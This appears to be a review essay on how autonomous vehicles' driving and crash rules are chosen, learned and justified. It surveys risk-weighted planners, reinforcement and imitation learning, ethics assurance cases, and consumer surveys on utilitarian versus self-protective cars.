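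Rulebooks make it easier to divide the work between the public and engineers. Ideally, Censi and colleagues would have national regulations set the priorities after a public debate and let developers settle whatever remains open. For instance, a car about to pass an obstacle may have to choose between crossing the lane line and passing very close. If the national rulebook doesn't rank staying in the lane against keeping a safe distance, the developer decides which matters more, including when the obstacle is a cyclist.

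The developer can also learn the required clearance from local driving data and rank the safety rules above it, so that bad data cannot override them. But the clearance around a cyclist also affects safety, so how well this ranking protects cyclists depends on what the higher rules cover. The published examples are simplified illustrations, not nuTonomy's exact specification, so they do not show how its cars ranked these rules.

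### Weighing the risks

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp avoid most strict rankings in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* by adding up weighted risks. Their planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one creates for every road user, and gives each path a penalty. The car briefly follows the path with the lowest penalty, and then the planner repeats the process.

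The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm is a number between 0 and 1, based on how often similar collisions in American crash records caused serious injury. It depends on the vehicles' speed, weight and angle, where they hit each other, and whether a vehicle's body protects the person.

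Weight matters because the lighter party's speed changes more in a crash. For example, a 1,500-kilogram car might run into the back of a cyclist who is moving 5 metres per second more slowly and weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle. Under the formula, the cyclist's speed would change by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3.

The formula leaves out age and gender. Geisslinger and colleagues also decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but their scale in effect counts the two equally. It measures the chance of any injury that is serious or worse, so two crashes with the same chance get the same score even if one is more likely to kill.

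Five principles then turn the risks into a choice:

- **Overall risk:** keep the average risk to all road users low. The team calls this the Bayes principle and takes it from utilitarian ethics.
- **Equality:** keep the differences between people's risks small, so that a low average does not hide a very high risk to one person.
- **Worst case:** keep the greatest possible harm low, however unlikely it is. This comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and its concern for the worst-off.
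- **Responsibility:** give less weight to risks that people bring on themselves. The team bases this on liability practice and on the European expert group's call for a culture of responsibility.
- **Maximum acceptable risk:** reject any path above a fixed limit if a safer one is available. Speed limits already do something similar without naming a number for the risk.

The limit applies before the others. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, for example, the car has to stay behind. The planner combines the other four principles in one formula:

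risk cost = *m* × average risk + *e* × average difference in risk + *h* × worst harm − *m* × discount for responsibility

Each letter is a weight that somebody has to choose. If a pedestrian runs into the road illegally, the discount could reduce how much the planner counts that pedestrian's risk, but never to zero. Motor vehicles also get a small discount because their mass creates danger, however well they are driven. This would put *w*, the weight of an occupant's death relative to a cyclist's, slightly below 1 for the driverless car. The team acknowledges that the planner cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

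An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. For simplicity, the worst harm is the same on every path and no discount is applied to anyone.

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk | Average | Difference | Cost if *m* = *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With equal weights, the car chooses path A. It would switch to B, where the average risk is lower but the cyclist is in more danger, only if *e* were less than a tenth of *m*. If path A is blocked, equal weights make the car prefer C to B, although C puts the occupant in more danger without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this levelling down, and with two road users the formula allows it whenever *e* is more than half of *m*. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations,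 but only as an example. They want a social consensus to settle the real weights, possibly with different values for different countries or even individuals.

The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner created much less risk than the selfish one for people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and a similar risk for the car itself. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car.

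The simulated crashes supported this less clearly. People outside the car, taken together, suffered similar amounts of harm under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this result to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

### Later planners

Tolksdorf and colleagues report that critics have accused the Geisslinger team of taking some principles out of context and combining ones that can conflict. They themselves object that the planner estimates every risk from the information available to the driverless car. A driver with the car in his blind spot has much less information, and may make a move that puts him in danger.

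Their 2026 planner therefore estimates how well other people can predict the car's next move, and gives the risk as they perceive it the same weight as the risk the car calculates. The planner merged into a narrow gap when the researchers set it to assume that others could predict the car well, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they set it to assume that others were uncertain. The equal weighting is also a value judgement. The researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand because good models of what other drivers expect do not exist yet.

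Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the Geisslinger team's measure of harm to train a network instead of scoring each path with a formula. They use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulation and learns which earn the most reward. They reward the car for making progress and penalise it for crashes and jerky driving. A separate limit caps the total risk it creates, which they calculate from average risk, equality and the worst case. They trained the network on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on another 75. The table gives the average risk scores under their strictest limit.

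| What the training penalised | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and poor driving only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Also risk to the car | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Also risk to everyone | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The car that considered everyone was also safer for its own occupants, perhaps because a car that stays out of other people's way has fewer close encounters. Under the loosest limit, however, the selfish car had the lower risk to itself. Tolksdorf and colleagues, by contrast, found that protecting others slightly increased the car's own risk. The two studies suggest that protecting others adds little or no risk for occupants on average, but that average can include many situations like the one with the cyclist and the lorry, where someone has to bear more risk.

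### Why a good simulation result is not enough

Simulation lets researchers change one weight, keep the traffic the same and see who becomes safer, without endangering anyone. The results are good evidence that a planner shifts risk in the direction its designers intended. But the designers also write the formula that measures the risk. Li and Okhrin train their network to lower a score and then test it with the same kind of score, so a mistake in the formula could affect both the training and the test.

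The simulated people also behave too simply. Other road users in both Geisslinger's and Tolksdorf's teams' tests followed fixed paths whatever the driverless car did. A real driver might brake when the car merges, and pedestrians might start stepping into the road once they learn that driverless cars always stop for them. The responsibility principle is meant to discourage pedestrians from doing this, but Geisslinger's team left it out of the test because nobody in the simulation could respond to it.

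Li and Okhrin assume that the car always has everyone's location. To calculate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, they take the paths these people actually followed and add random error, whereas a car on the road has to predict those paths. The choice of scenarios also affects the results: 547 of the 683 in the study by Tolksdorf and colleagues were variations on a T-junction, so the totals reflect junctions more than passing a cyclist on a long straight road.

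The other scores, like the Tolksdorf team's percentages, cannot be converted into lives. No number of simulations can show whether *e* should be half of *m* or twice *m*, because that depends on how much inequality people ought to accept.

### Rules learned from people

In imitation learning, a network receives a recording of a traffic scene and predicts what the human driver did next. Training adjusts the network to make its predictions more accurate, and the car then drives as the network predicts a person would. Nobody has to write down how much room to leave a cyclist. If drivers leave a cyclist 1 metre of room in 70 of 100 clips and 1.5 metres in the other 30, a simple network trained to minimise its squared error would leave 1.15 metres, even though no driver in the clips left that distance and no engineer chose it.

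Developers can also train software on people's judgements instead of their driving. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests this on crash dilemmas, with a technique that many AI companies use to make chatbots more helpful. The software takes over only when braking cannot prevent a crash, and then chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

The team wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that gave the correct answer to each under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was the action that hurt the fewest pedestrians, which meant swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course. A program could get that version right by learning to give this one answer every time, so the researchers used it only to check that the training worked.

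Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, then compared pairs of actions and chose the more ethical one. A network called a reward model learned to score each action so that the scores predicted their choices. The equation that turns scores into predictions has the same form as the one the virtual-reality study of drivers used for its "value of life". If one action scores one point more than another, the equation predicts that the raters will prefer it about 73% of the time.

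The driving software then trained for two million steps. Its reward gave 70% of the weight to the raters' preferences and 30% to safety rules written by the team.

After this training, the software gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without the human feedback, its rate peaked at 90.3% during training, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to saving the most people, and that the software faithfully learned "ethics" as people practise it.

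The results don't support so broad a conclusion. With only two raters, their personal tastes cannot be separated from what people in general prefer. The software also never swerved left, although always doing so would have given the utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice does not obviously explain why it would swerve right but never left, and a caption in the same paper attributes this to the reward model fitting noise in the preferences. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers, such as speeds and pedestrian counts, so the software never had to drive.

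The study shows how hard it could be to trace a rule that came from human feedback. Readers know about the two raters because the paper describes them, but a passenger in a car trained this way could not find out whose instincts had shaped what it did in an emergency, whether they were those of two students or ten thousand strangers.

### Whether a learned rule has an author

Developers can reply that people make many deliberate choices when they train a network, starting with the choice of data. British officials want developers to use data from attentive, law-abiding drivers. An engineer could go further and delete half of the clips in which drivers leave the cyclist only 1 metre. The network would then leave 1.23 metres instead of 1.15. The engineer would clearly be responsible for the change, but wouldn't have chosen 1.23 metres or had a reason to prefer it to 1.3.

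The rules in a safety layer are easier to trace to people, because someone has to write the limits and a regulator could ask why they were chosen. Waymo describes separate software that checks the paths its networks produce, and Mobileye says its RSS rules can constrain any driving policy, learned or not. But a limit affects the car's behaviour only when the car reaches it. If the safety layer requires 1 metre between the car and a cyclist and the network leaves 1.15, the layer doesn't intervene, and the distance still comes from the training data. Tesla describes a single network trained on examples. In that design, the data would explain even more of the car's behaviour, although the company also chooses which examples to use.

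The rewards in reinforcement learning are deliberate too, and Waymo uses rewards and penalties in its simulations. Li and Okhrin publish theirs, which makes it possible to examine them:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −10 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |
| Leaving the road | −15 |

Under Li and Okhrin's rewards, hitting a cyclist is one and a half times as bad as hitting a car, and exactly as bad as leaving the road. If these were the only rewards, a car certain to either leave the road or hit a pedestrian would score the same either way. A car that could give up its trip for a score of zero would continue unless the chance of hitting a cyclist was above 62.5%, because 25 × (1 − 0.625) − 15 × 0.625 = 0. The separate limit on risk exists to prevent such behaviour. Both comparisons follow from numbers Li and Okhrin chose,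 though they probably did not intend either as a moral position.

The researchers' network also learned behaviour they had not specified. When it came up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, it stayed behind, while the other versions tried to squeeze past. The researchers had given cyclists no special priority when they set the penalty for risk, so they had not chosen this behaviour, though they could explain the incentives behind it.

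A learned rule therefore has people who influenced it, and often a documented procedure, but it may lack the third part of an origin, a reason for this rule rather than a slightly different one. The developer can supply that reason later. If a company measures how much room its cars leave cyclists, finds that it is 1.15 metres and releases the software anyway, it has adopted that distance and can be asked to defend it. If it never measures the distance, there is no decision about it for the public to understand.

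### Experts' reasons for everyday choices

Some researchers have tried to collect the reasons for a car's decisions before anyone writes or trains the software. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. It starts from a theory called meaningful human control, which holds that an automated system should respond to the reasons people would give for acting one way or another.

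The interviews included a video of a commuter whose driverless car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The commuter has an important meeting and will arrive on time only if the car keeps its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is empty, and no safe place to pass is in view. The law favours waiting, the commuter would like to overtake, and the cyclist may dislike having a car close behind.

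The experts' answers about manoeuvres in general fell into 13 categories of reasons, from broad moral values to the details of steering and braking. In the cyclist case, they consistently put safety first, were flexible about the traffic rules, and balanced efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. Suryana and colleagues propose allowing a car to depart from the letter of the law when strict obedience would undermine important values and the departure is justified.

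To let a car sometimes cross a double line, a rulebook would have to rank safety above the rule against crossing but allow some exceptions to that rule, which a strict ranking cannot easily express. A weighted planner would give crossing a penalty that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Either way, someone has to decide whether saving a commuter ten minutes justifies crossing the line.

An engineer could record the reasons given in the interviews, but that would not make the result a public choice. The researchers found the first participants through their own professional networks and others through referrals, and 18 of the 35 people they approached took part. People who study driverless cars may be more willing to bend a traffic rule than cyclists who rely on it for protection.

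### Recording where a rule came from

Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, propose a document that would connect such reasons to the finished software. They call it an ethics assurance case. It extends the kind of safety case on which the UN rules rely. Their version has four requirements:

1. The developer defines the ethical requirements for the car.
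2. The developer preserves their meaning when turning them into detailed design requirements.
3. The developer provides evidence that the car meets them.
4. The developer checks whether new behaviour conflicts with them after the car goes on sale, and deals with any conflict.

To meet the first requirement, the developer could cite laws, public consultations, earlier designs or academic work, and would have to explain why these were sufficient. The second requires a risk profile, a statement of which risks the developer has traded against each other and why. Menon and Alexander describe two possible profiles. Under fairness in improvement, the developer tries to reduce everyone's risk by the same amount, while under fairness in outcome, the developer tries to leave everyone with the same risk.

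These two kinds of fairness lead to different positions in the lane. In the earlier invented example, human drivers caused 4 cyclist deaths and 3 occupant deaths per billion passes.

| Position of the driverless car | Cyclist deaths avoided | Occupant deaths avoided | Cyclist deaths remaining | Occupant deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nearer the lorry | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

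Keeping to the middle of the lane comes closer to equal improvement, while driving nearer the lorry comes closer to equal outcomes. A company could call either position fair. The assurance case would require the company to state which kind of fairness it means before choosing a position, and then to show that the software follows that choice.

Menon and Alexander also think that developers have a duty to tell the public about these trade-offs. If a design puts passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', both groups should know, because people cannot give informed consent to a risk that nobody has explained. They acknowledge that human drivers do not ask pedestrians for consent either. Like the public-reason case for disclosure, this duty would hold whatever the effect on sales.

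For a learned driving policy, the fourth requirement may be the most useful. A developer who could not explain in advance a distance of 1.15 metres would have to notice it, compare it with the stated risk profile, and either justify it or retrain the network. But Menon and Alexander offer only a template, and had not yet applied it to a real vehicle. Because the developer would write the case, an outside reviewer would need access to the data and test results to know whether the developer had based the design on the recorded reasons or added them afterwards.

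## Experiments on which cars people would buy or ride in

If a company published the rule its cars follow in a crash, some customers might decide not to buy one. Since 2015, researchers have tested this by describing cars with different rules and asking people which they would buy. These experiments vary what the rule does but not who wrote it. They are still relevant to whether people must understand a rule's origins to accept it, because buyers who don't care what a rule does are less likely to ask where it came from.

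### Six studies of American buyers

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online studies for their 2016 paper between June and November 2015. The 1,928 participants were US residents who earned 25 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read about a car that was about to hit pedestrians and could avoid them only by killing someone else, usually its own passenger.

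In the first study, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median answer for the most moral way to program cars was 85. The second study, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

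Participants were much less keen to own a utilitarian car. In the third study, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy each type on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for the self-protective car, but 19 for the utilitarian car when participants imagined that it would sacrifice them and a relative riding with them. They still rated the sacrifice as moral. In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 for the participant's own.

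The last two studies asked about regulation. Among the 376 people in the fifth, average support for a law enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. Among the 393 people in the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that people gave these answers at the beginning of a public debate and that their views might not last.

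The drop from 59 to 21 seems to reflect mainly a dislike of the rule itself, rather than of government interference. The utilitarian car had already scored 19 in the third study, where the purchase question did not involve the government. This comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and questions.

### Approving of a rule and avoiding it

People can approve of utilitarian cars and refuse to buy one without contradicting themselves. As in Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma, each person is safest when their own car is self-protective and everyone else's car is utilitarian. Similarly, many people admire those who donate a kidney to a stranger but don't donate one themselves.

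Self-interest explains the opposition to regulation less easily. Anna and Ben, in the earlier example, would both vote for a utilitarian law, but most of the American participants did not want one. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in *Commentary: The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that some participants may have forgotten that car buyers are also pedestrians, because the scenarios often asked them to imagine themselves only in the car. The commentary has no new data, but if it is right, reminding people that they also walk should increase their support for a law. A selfish buyer would still want a self-protective car.

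A later survey tested a similar reminder. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan which of four cars they would buy: one that always saves its occupants, one that always saves pedestrians, one that saves the larger number of people, or one that chooses at random. Participants then answered twice more, first imagining a young relative who was often a passenger, then one who was often a pedestrian.

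| Rule chosen | No relative mentioned | Relative often a passenger | Relative often a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: always save occupants | 23% | 57% | – |
| Britain: always save pedestrians | 23% | – | 50% |
| Japan: always save occupants | 16% | 40% | – |
| Japan: always save pedestrians | 57% | – | 74% |

The answers about passengers make sense as a way to protect the family. The answers about pedestrians are harder to explain, because a parent's own car is a tiny part of the traffic a child meets on foot. Buying a car that saves pedestrians would do little for that child unless other people bought one too. Some participants may therefore have answered as if they were choosing the rule for every car, though the question was about their own.

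### Mandatory and personal settings

The same survey compared cars with mandatory rules to a car whose rule was still undecided. Takaguchi and colleagues first asked participants to imagine that in ten years driverless cars would be safer than ordinary ones and cost the same, and to ignore any worries about privacy or liability. Under these favourable assumptions, 74% of the British participants and 82% of the Japanese said they were likely to buy one.

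Participants then learned about the crash rules and rated how likely they were to buy a car if every car had to follow the same rule. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the crash rules | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Every car saves the larger number | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Every car saves pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |
| Every car saves its occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |

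All three mandates reduced interest in both countries. Of the three, the mandate to save occupants drew the largest share of likely buyers in Britain (47%), while the mandate to save pedestrians drew the largest share in Japan (60%). Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal setting would attract the most buyers.

The survey doesn't quite test this, because nobody rated how likely they were to buy a car whose rule they could choose. Participants answered the first question before they had seen the rules, so the drop could partly come from thinking about fatal crashes. Better evidence for the conclusion is that 77% of the British participants and 79% of the Japanese were likely to buy a car under at least one of the three mandates. Most of these people would presumably want a car if they could choose its rule.

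A small virtual-reality experiment also suggests that people value having a choice. Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* reports that 48 participants had five seconds to decide what the car should do when a sinkhole appeared. Being able to choose increased their trust in the technology and their willingness to buy it. But deciding during an emergency is different from choosing a setting months in advance, and a real crash may leave no time to decide.

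Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a utilitarian mandate could lead to more road deaths by putting buyers off, as do Takaguchi and colleagues. Even a small drop in use could be enough. Suppose a town would have 100 road deaths a year if everyone drove an ordinary car and 10 if everyone used a driverless one, and a mandate would reduce the 10 to 9. If 74% of people use driverless cars without the mandate, the town has 0.26 × 100 + 0.74 × 10, or 33.4, deaths a year. With the mandate, it has more deaths than that if the share of users falls below about 73.2%. At 47%, it has 57.2 deaths a year.

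The mandate would therefore do harm if it put off even one person in a hundred. This assumes that people do what they said in the survey, and that those who are put off keep driving themselves. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could start with personal settings and introduce a mandate once driverless cars have replaced most ordinary ones. By then, refusing a driverless car might no longer mean driving a more dangerous one.

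### The price of a crash rule

In the last part of the survey, participants chose between pairs of cars with different rules and prices. Takaguchi and colleagues expressed the value of each rule in pounds, with the rule that saves the larger number set at zero. Their model compares two cars, A and B, like this:

advantage of A = (price of B − price of A) + (value of A's rule − value of B's rule)

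People are more likely to choose one car over another when its advantage is larger. On average, the British participants valued the rule that always saves pedestrians at −£10,700 and the one that always saves occupants at −£3,170. The Japanese participants valued them at +£4,180 and −£6,470, respectively. The average British participant would therefore rather pay £19,000 for a car that saves the larger number than £15,000 for one that always saves pedestrians, because saving the larger number is worth more than the extra £4,000 to them.

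These are large sums for a rule that most owners would never see in action. Prices in the survey ran from £15,000 to £23,000, so the two cars in a pair never differed by more than £8,000, and the figure of £10,700 is an extrapolation from the model. The cars in each pair also differed only in price and rule, so participants had no other features to weigh.

### Surveys in which neither car is popular

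Some other surveys found a weaker preference for self-protective cars over utilitarian ones. In *Causes of Social Dilemma*, Morita and Managi (2019) repeated the American questions with 14,829 people in Japan who had at least some intention of buying a driverless car. The average likelihood of buying was 38.8 out of 100 for a utilitarian car, which minimised deaths, and 41.9 for a self-protective one. About 37% preferred the self-protective car and 32% the utilitarian one, while 17% gave both a zero.

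People who expected driverless cars to reduce accidents favoured the self-protective car more strongly than others did, although they also rated the passenger's sacrifice as more moral. Morita and Managi suggest that these people may trust the car to carry out its program exactly, even when it would kill them, or may think dilemmas will be so rare that a selfish car does little harm. Persuading people that the cars are safe might therefore not make them want the utilitarian one. But the survey shows only a correlation and did not test what happens when people's confidence changes. In a separate choice experiment, *Autonomous vehicles* (Morita and Managi, 2020) found that Japanese consumers would not pay enough for the technology for it to gain a meaningful market share.

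For *Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles?*, Liu and Liu (2021) surveyed 580 people in China. Respondents were more willing to use a selfish car than a utilitarian one and would pay more for it, but their intention to use either was too weak to suggest wide adoption. Liu and Liu conclude that people's lukewarm attitude to driverless cars in general is a more pressing problem than the choice of a crash rule.

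In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) asked 460 people in China about four rules for driverless cars. 44% would buy a utilitarian car, 42% a self-protective one, and 56% one that minimised the highest probability of death that anyone faced. The most popular, at 77%, was a hybrid that protected its passenger whenever the passenger was in danger and otherwise saved the larger group of pedestrians.

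The hybrid's popularity is odd, because it treats its owner the same way the self-protective car does. When saving five pedestrians would kill the passenger, both cars kill the pedestrians. They differ only when the passenger is safe and the car has to choose between pedestrians. Sui sees the result as a compromise between self-preservation and concern for others, and some participants may have valued the extra protection for pedestrians. But the survey described the self-protective car as directly sacrificing pedestrians and the hybrid as giving priority to the passenger, which sounds kinder. It also showed everyone the hybrid last, after three rules that many had already rejected.

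### Crash rules against safety and liability

All these surveys made the crash rule the main difference between the cars. A choice experiment published in January 2026 put it in competition with other things that buyers care about. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, presented 1,032 Koreans with cars that differed in five ways:

- whether the car protected the driver or a pedestrian
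- who was responsible for an accident
- the annual probability of an accident
- whether the algorithm was personalised
- the price

Whether the car protected the driver or a pedestrian had no significant effect on how attractive people found it. People found a car substantially more acceptable when an accident was less likely, and when the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver. Kim and colleagues conclude that consumers put measurable safety and clear accountability ahead of abstract ethical logic.

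Even a selfish buyer has good reason to put overall safety first. Suppose that ordinary crashes kill 50 of every 10 million occupants a year, and that a utilitarian crash rule would add one death. A car that avoids a tenth of the ordinary crashes would save five of those 50 lives, so the buyer should choose it even if it follows the utilitarian rule. Liability also matters to buyers, because an owner is more likely to be billed for a minor collision than to be in a crash that forces a choice between deaths.

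Respondents may still have cared about the rule even though it had no average effect. If half wanted the car to protect the driver and half wanted it to protect pedestrians, their preferences would cancel out. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for such differences, and found that men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protected the driver. A carmaker could lose some customers by choosing either rule, although it would gain others.

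This result is compatible with the large sums in the British and Japanese survey. That survey measured which rule people prefer when the cars are equally safe and liability doesn't matter, while the Korean experiment tested whether that preference holds when safety and liability vary. Real cars will differ in safety, so the Korean design is closer to an actual purchase.

### How safe the car has to be

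In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that most people would want a driverless car to be much safer than a human driver before they accepted it. Their three studies had 4,566 American participants, and they registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The first study used a nationally representative sample of 1,745 people. Half said how much safer than the average driver a driverless car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than average. A RAND Corporation report had estimated that introducing the cars at that level of safety, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

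Shariff and colleagues suspected that many people reject such a car because they think they drive better than it would. The median participant estimated that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Some of this confidence could be justified. In the earlier example of 90 careful drivers and 10 dangerous ones, the average was 4 crashes per million miles, and the careful drivers had 2. Ninety per cent of drivers could then truthfully claim that half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them.

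The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however skewed the figures are, so many of these participants must have been wrong.

People who rated their own driving highly also demanded more from the car. In the first study, participants who thought they were safer than a given car were much less likely to accept it. For cars 50%, 75% or 90% safer than average, their odds of accepting (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were less than a quarter of other people's. In the second study, their odds were a little over half of other people's. Part of this link may come from the use of sliders, since someone who tends to drag them to the right would give high answers about both their own driving and the safety they require.

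The third study, with 1,925 people, tested whether people would demand less safety if they thought less highly of their own driving. The researchers told half of them that most people overestimate their own abilities, including their driving. These participants rated their own driving about 12 percentage points lower than the other half rated theirs, and they were willing to accept a less safe human driver. But the level of safety they wanted from a driverless car hardly changed. On average, participants in the study wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

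Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames people's belief that they are above-average drivers for slowing the adoption of safer cars. The third study gives some reason to doubt this, because weakening that belief did not make people more willing to ride in a driverless car. They may dislike handing control to software, a dislike psychologists call algorithm aversion.

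Another possible explanation is betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of harm from something meant to protect us. Shariff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The second vaccine was safer overall. A utilitarian car may provoke the same reaction, because its owner buys it partly for safety but it might kill them by design.

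### Imagined cars and imagined deaths

None of these participants had to spend their own money on a car. Takaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that people may not do what they say, and that their samples may not represent the wider population. Comparisons between two cars in the same survey are probably more reliable than the percentage who say they would buy either one, because a general tendency to exaggerate would affect the answers about both. But comparing cars doesn't help if the question makes people think about something they would ignore in a showroom.

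A small German experiment suggests that the question can have this effect. In *Let the Driver off the Hook?* (2024), Kuhn, Reit and colleagues gave 33 people from a university an eight-minute ride in a driverless-car simulator. Each participant then saw pictures of four possible endings to an emergency, in random order, and rated how likely they were to use such a car.

| Ending | Average intention to use the car |
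|---|---|
| The car stops and nobody dies | 4.97 |
| The participant dies | 3.17 |
| An elderly pedestrian dies | 3.39 |
| A child dies | 3.15 |

Any death reduced interest in the car, and the differences between the three fatal endings were not statistically significant. A sample of 33 is too small to rule out a modest preference among them. Still, the study suggests that some of the reluctance in other surveys comes from picturing a fatal crash rather than disliking a particular rule. This applies especially to the drop in interest under mandatory rules in the British and Japanese survey.

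Real buyers will not usually see a picture of themselves dying in a crash before they buy a car, but they might see news coverage of a similar crash. Bonnefon and colleagues expect crash dilemmas to attract publicity out of proportion to their frequency, and a single real case could make the rule as prominent as it is in a survey.

Hardly any of the participants in the 2015 studies can have ridden in a driverless car, so they were also judging an unfamiliar experience. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who were nervous at first but soon relaxed, sometimes too much. Most of the experiments asked about buying a car, although people can now hail a driverless taxi for a single trip. A taxi passenger doesn't have to spend £19,000 or choose an ethics setting, and may never find out that the car has a crash rule.

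## Experiments on explaining the rule and naming its source

Testing the 2018 claim requires an experiment that keeps the rule the same and varies what people know about its origin, unlike the surveys of car buyers, which varied the rule.

### The ideal test

Such an experiment could use a rule from ordinary driving, for instance that the car leaves cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room. All participants would read the same rule and safety record, and researchers would randomly assign them to groups. One group would learn nothing more. The others would also learn who chose the distance, by what procedure and on what grounds, with a different rule-maker for each group. Bonnefon and colleagues name three candidates: the people who buy the cars, the manufacturers and the government. Finally, participants would say whether they would ride in the car, cycle or drive next to it, and support a law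 that allowed it.

These experiments need a group that isn't told who wrote the rule, because comparing responses to a government's rule and a company's shows only whether people care who wrote it, not whether they need to know this before they accept the rule. Some invented results illustrate the difference.

| What participants learn about the 1.5 metres | Would ride in the car |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
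| Parliament chose it after a public consultation | 60% |
| The manufacturer chose it to keep journeys short | 40% |

The origin people are told about changes their answers by 20 percentage points. Averaging the two informed groups hides this effect, because their average is 50%, the same as the uninformed group's. Researchers who tested only the parliament would conclude that disclosure raises acceptance, and those who tested only the manufacturer would conclude that it lowers acceptance.

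The first row also tests the strict claim that people will accept the cars only if they understand where the principles come from. If half of the uninformed group would ride anyway, that claim is false, though the weaker claim that knowing the origin changes some people's minds could still be true. Before hearing anything about crash rules, most participants in the British and Japanese survey of buyers said they would probably buy a driverless car, which hints that the strict claim is false. But some may have assumed that a regulator had dealt with the rules, so they may still have cared where the rules came from.

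The experiment would need almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise to 55%, it would need almost 1,600 per group.

A limited search found no experiment of this kind, though one may exist. In the closest studies, understanding a rule, agreeing with it, trusting its author and feeling reassured can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a passenger learns that her car moves towards a lorry to protect a cyclist. She may understand the rule but disagree with it because she bears the extra risk, and still trust the regulator who chose it. Another passenger may feel reassured by the car's pleasant voice without knowing that the rule exists. The ideal test would measure all four responses separately, with a short quiz to check understanding.

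### Explanations during the ride

People often say they want explanations. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024), nearly all of the 41 participants said a lack of trust made them less willing to adopt driverless cars, and many thought explanations would make them more comfortable. They wanted to know that the car had noticed what was around it, how it would behave in particular situations, and why it made its decisions. These requests are mostly about predicting what the car will do, which was also the main concern of the 2017 commentary behind the Moral Machine team's claim. They also reflect what people expect to help them, which may differ from what would actually help.

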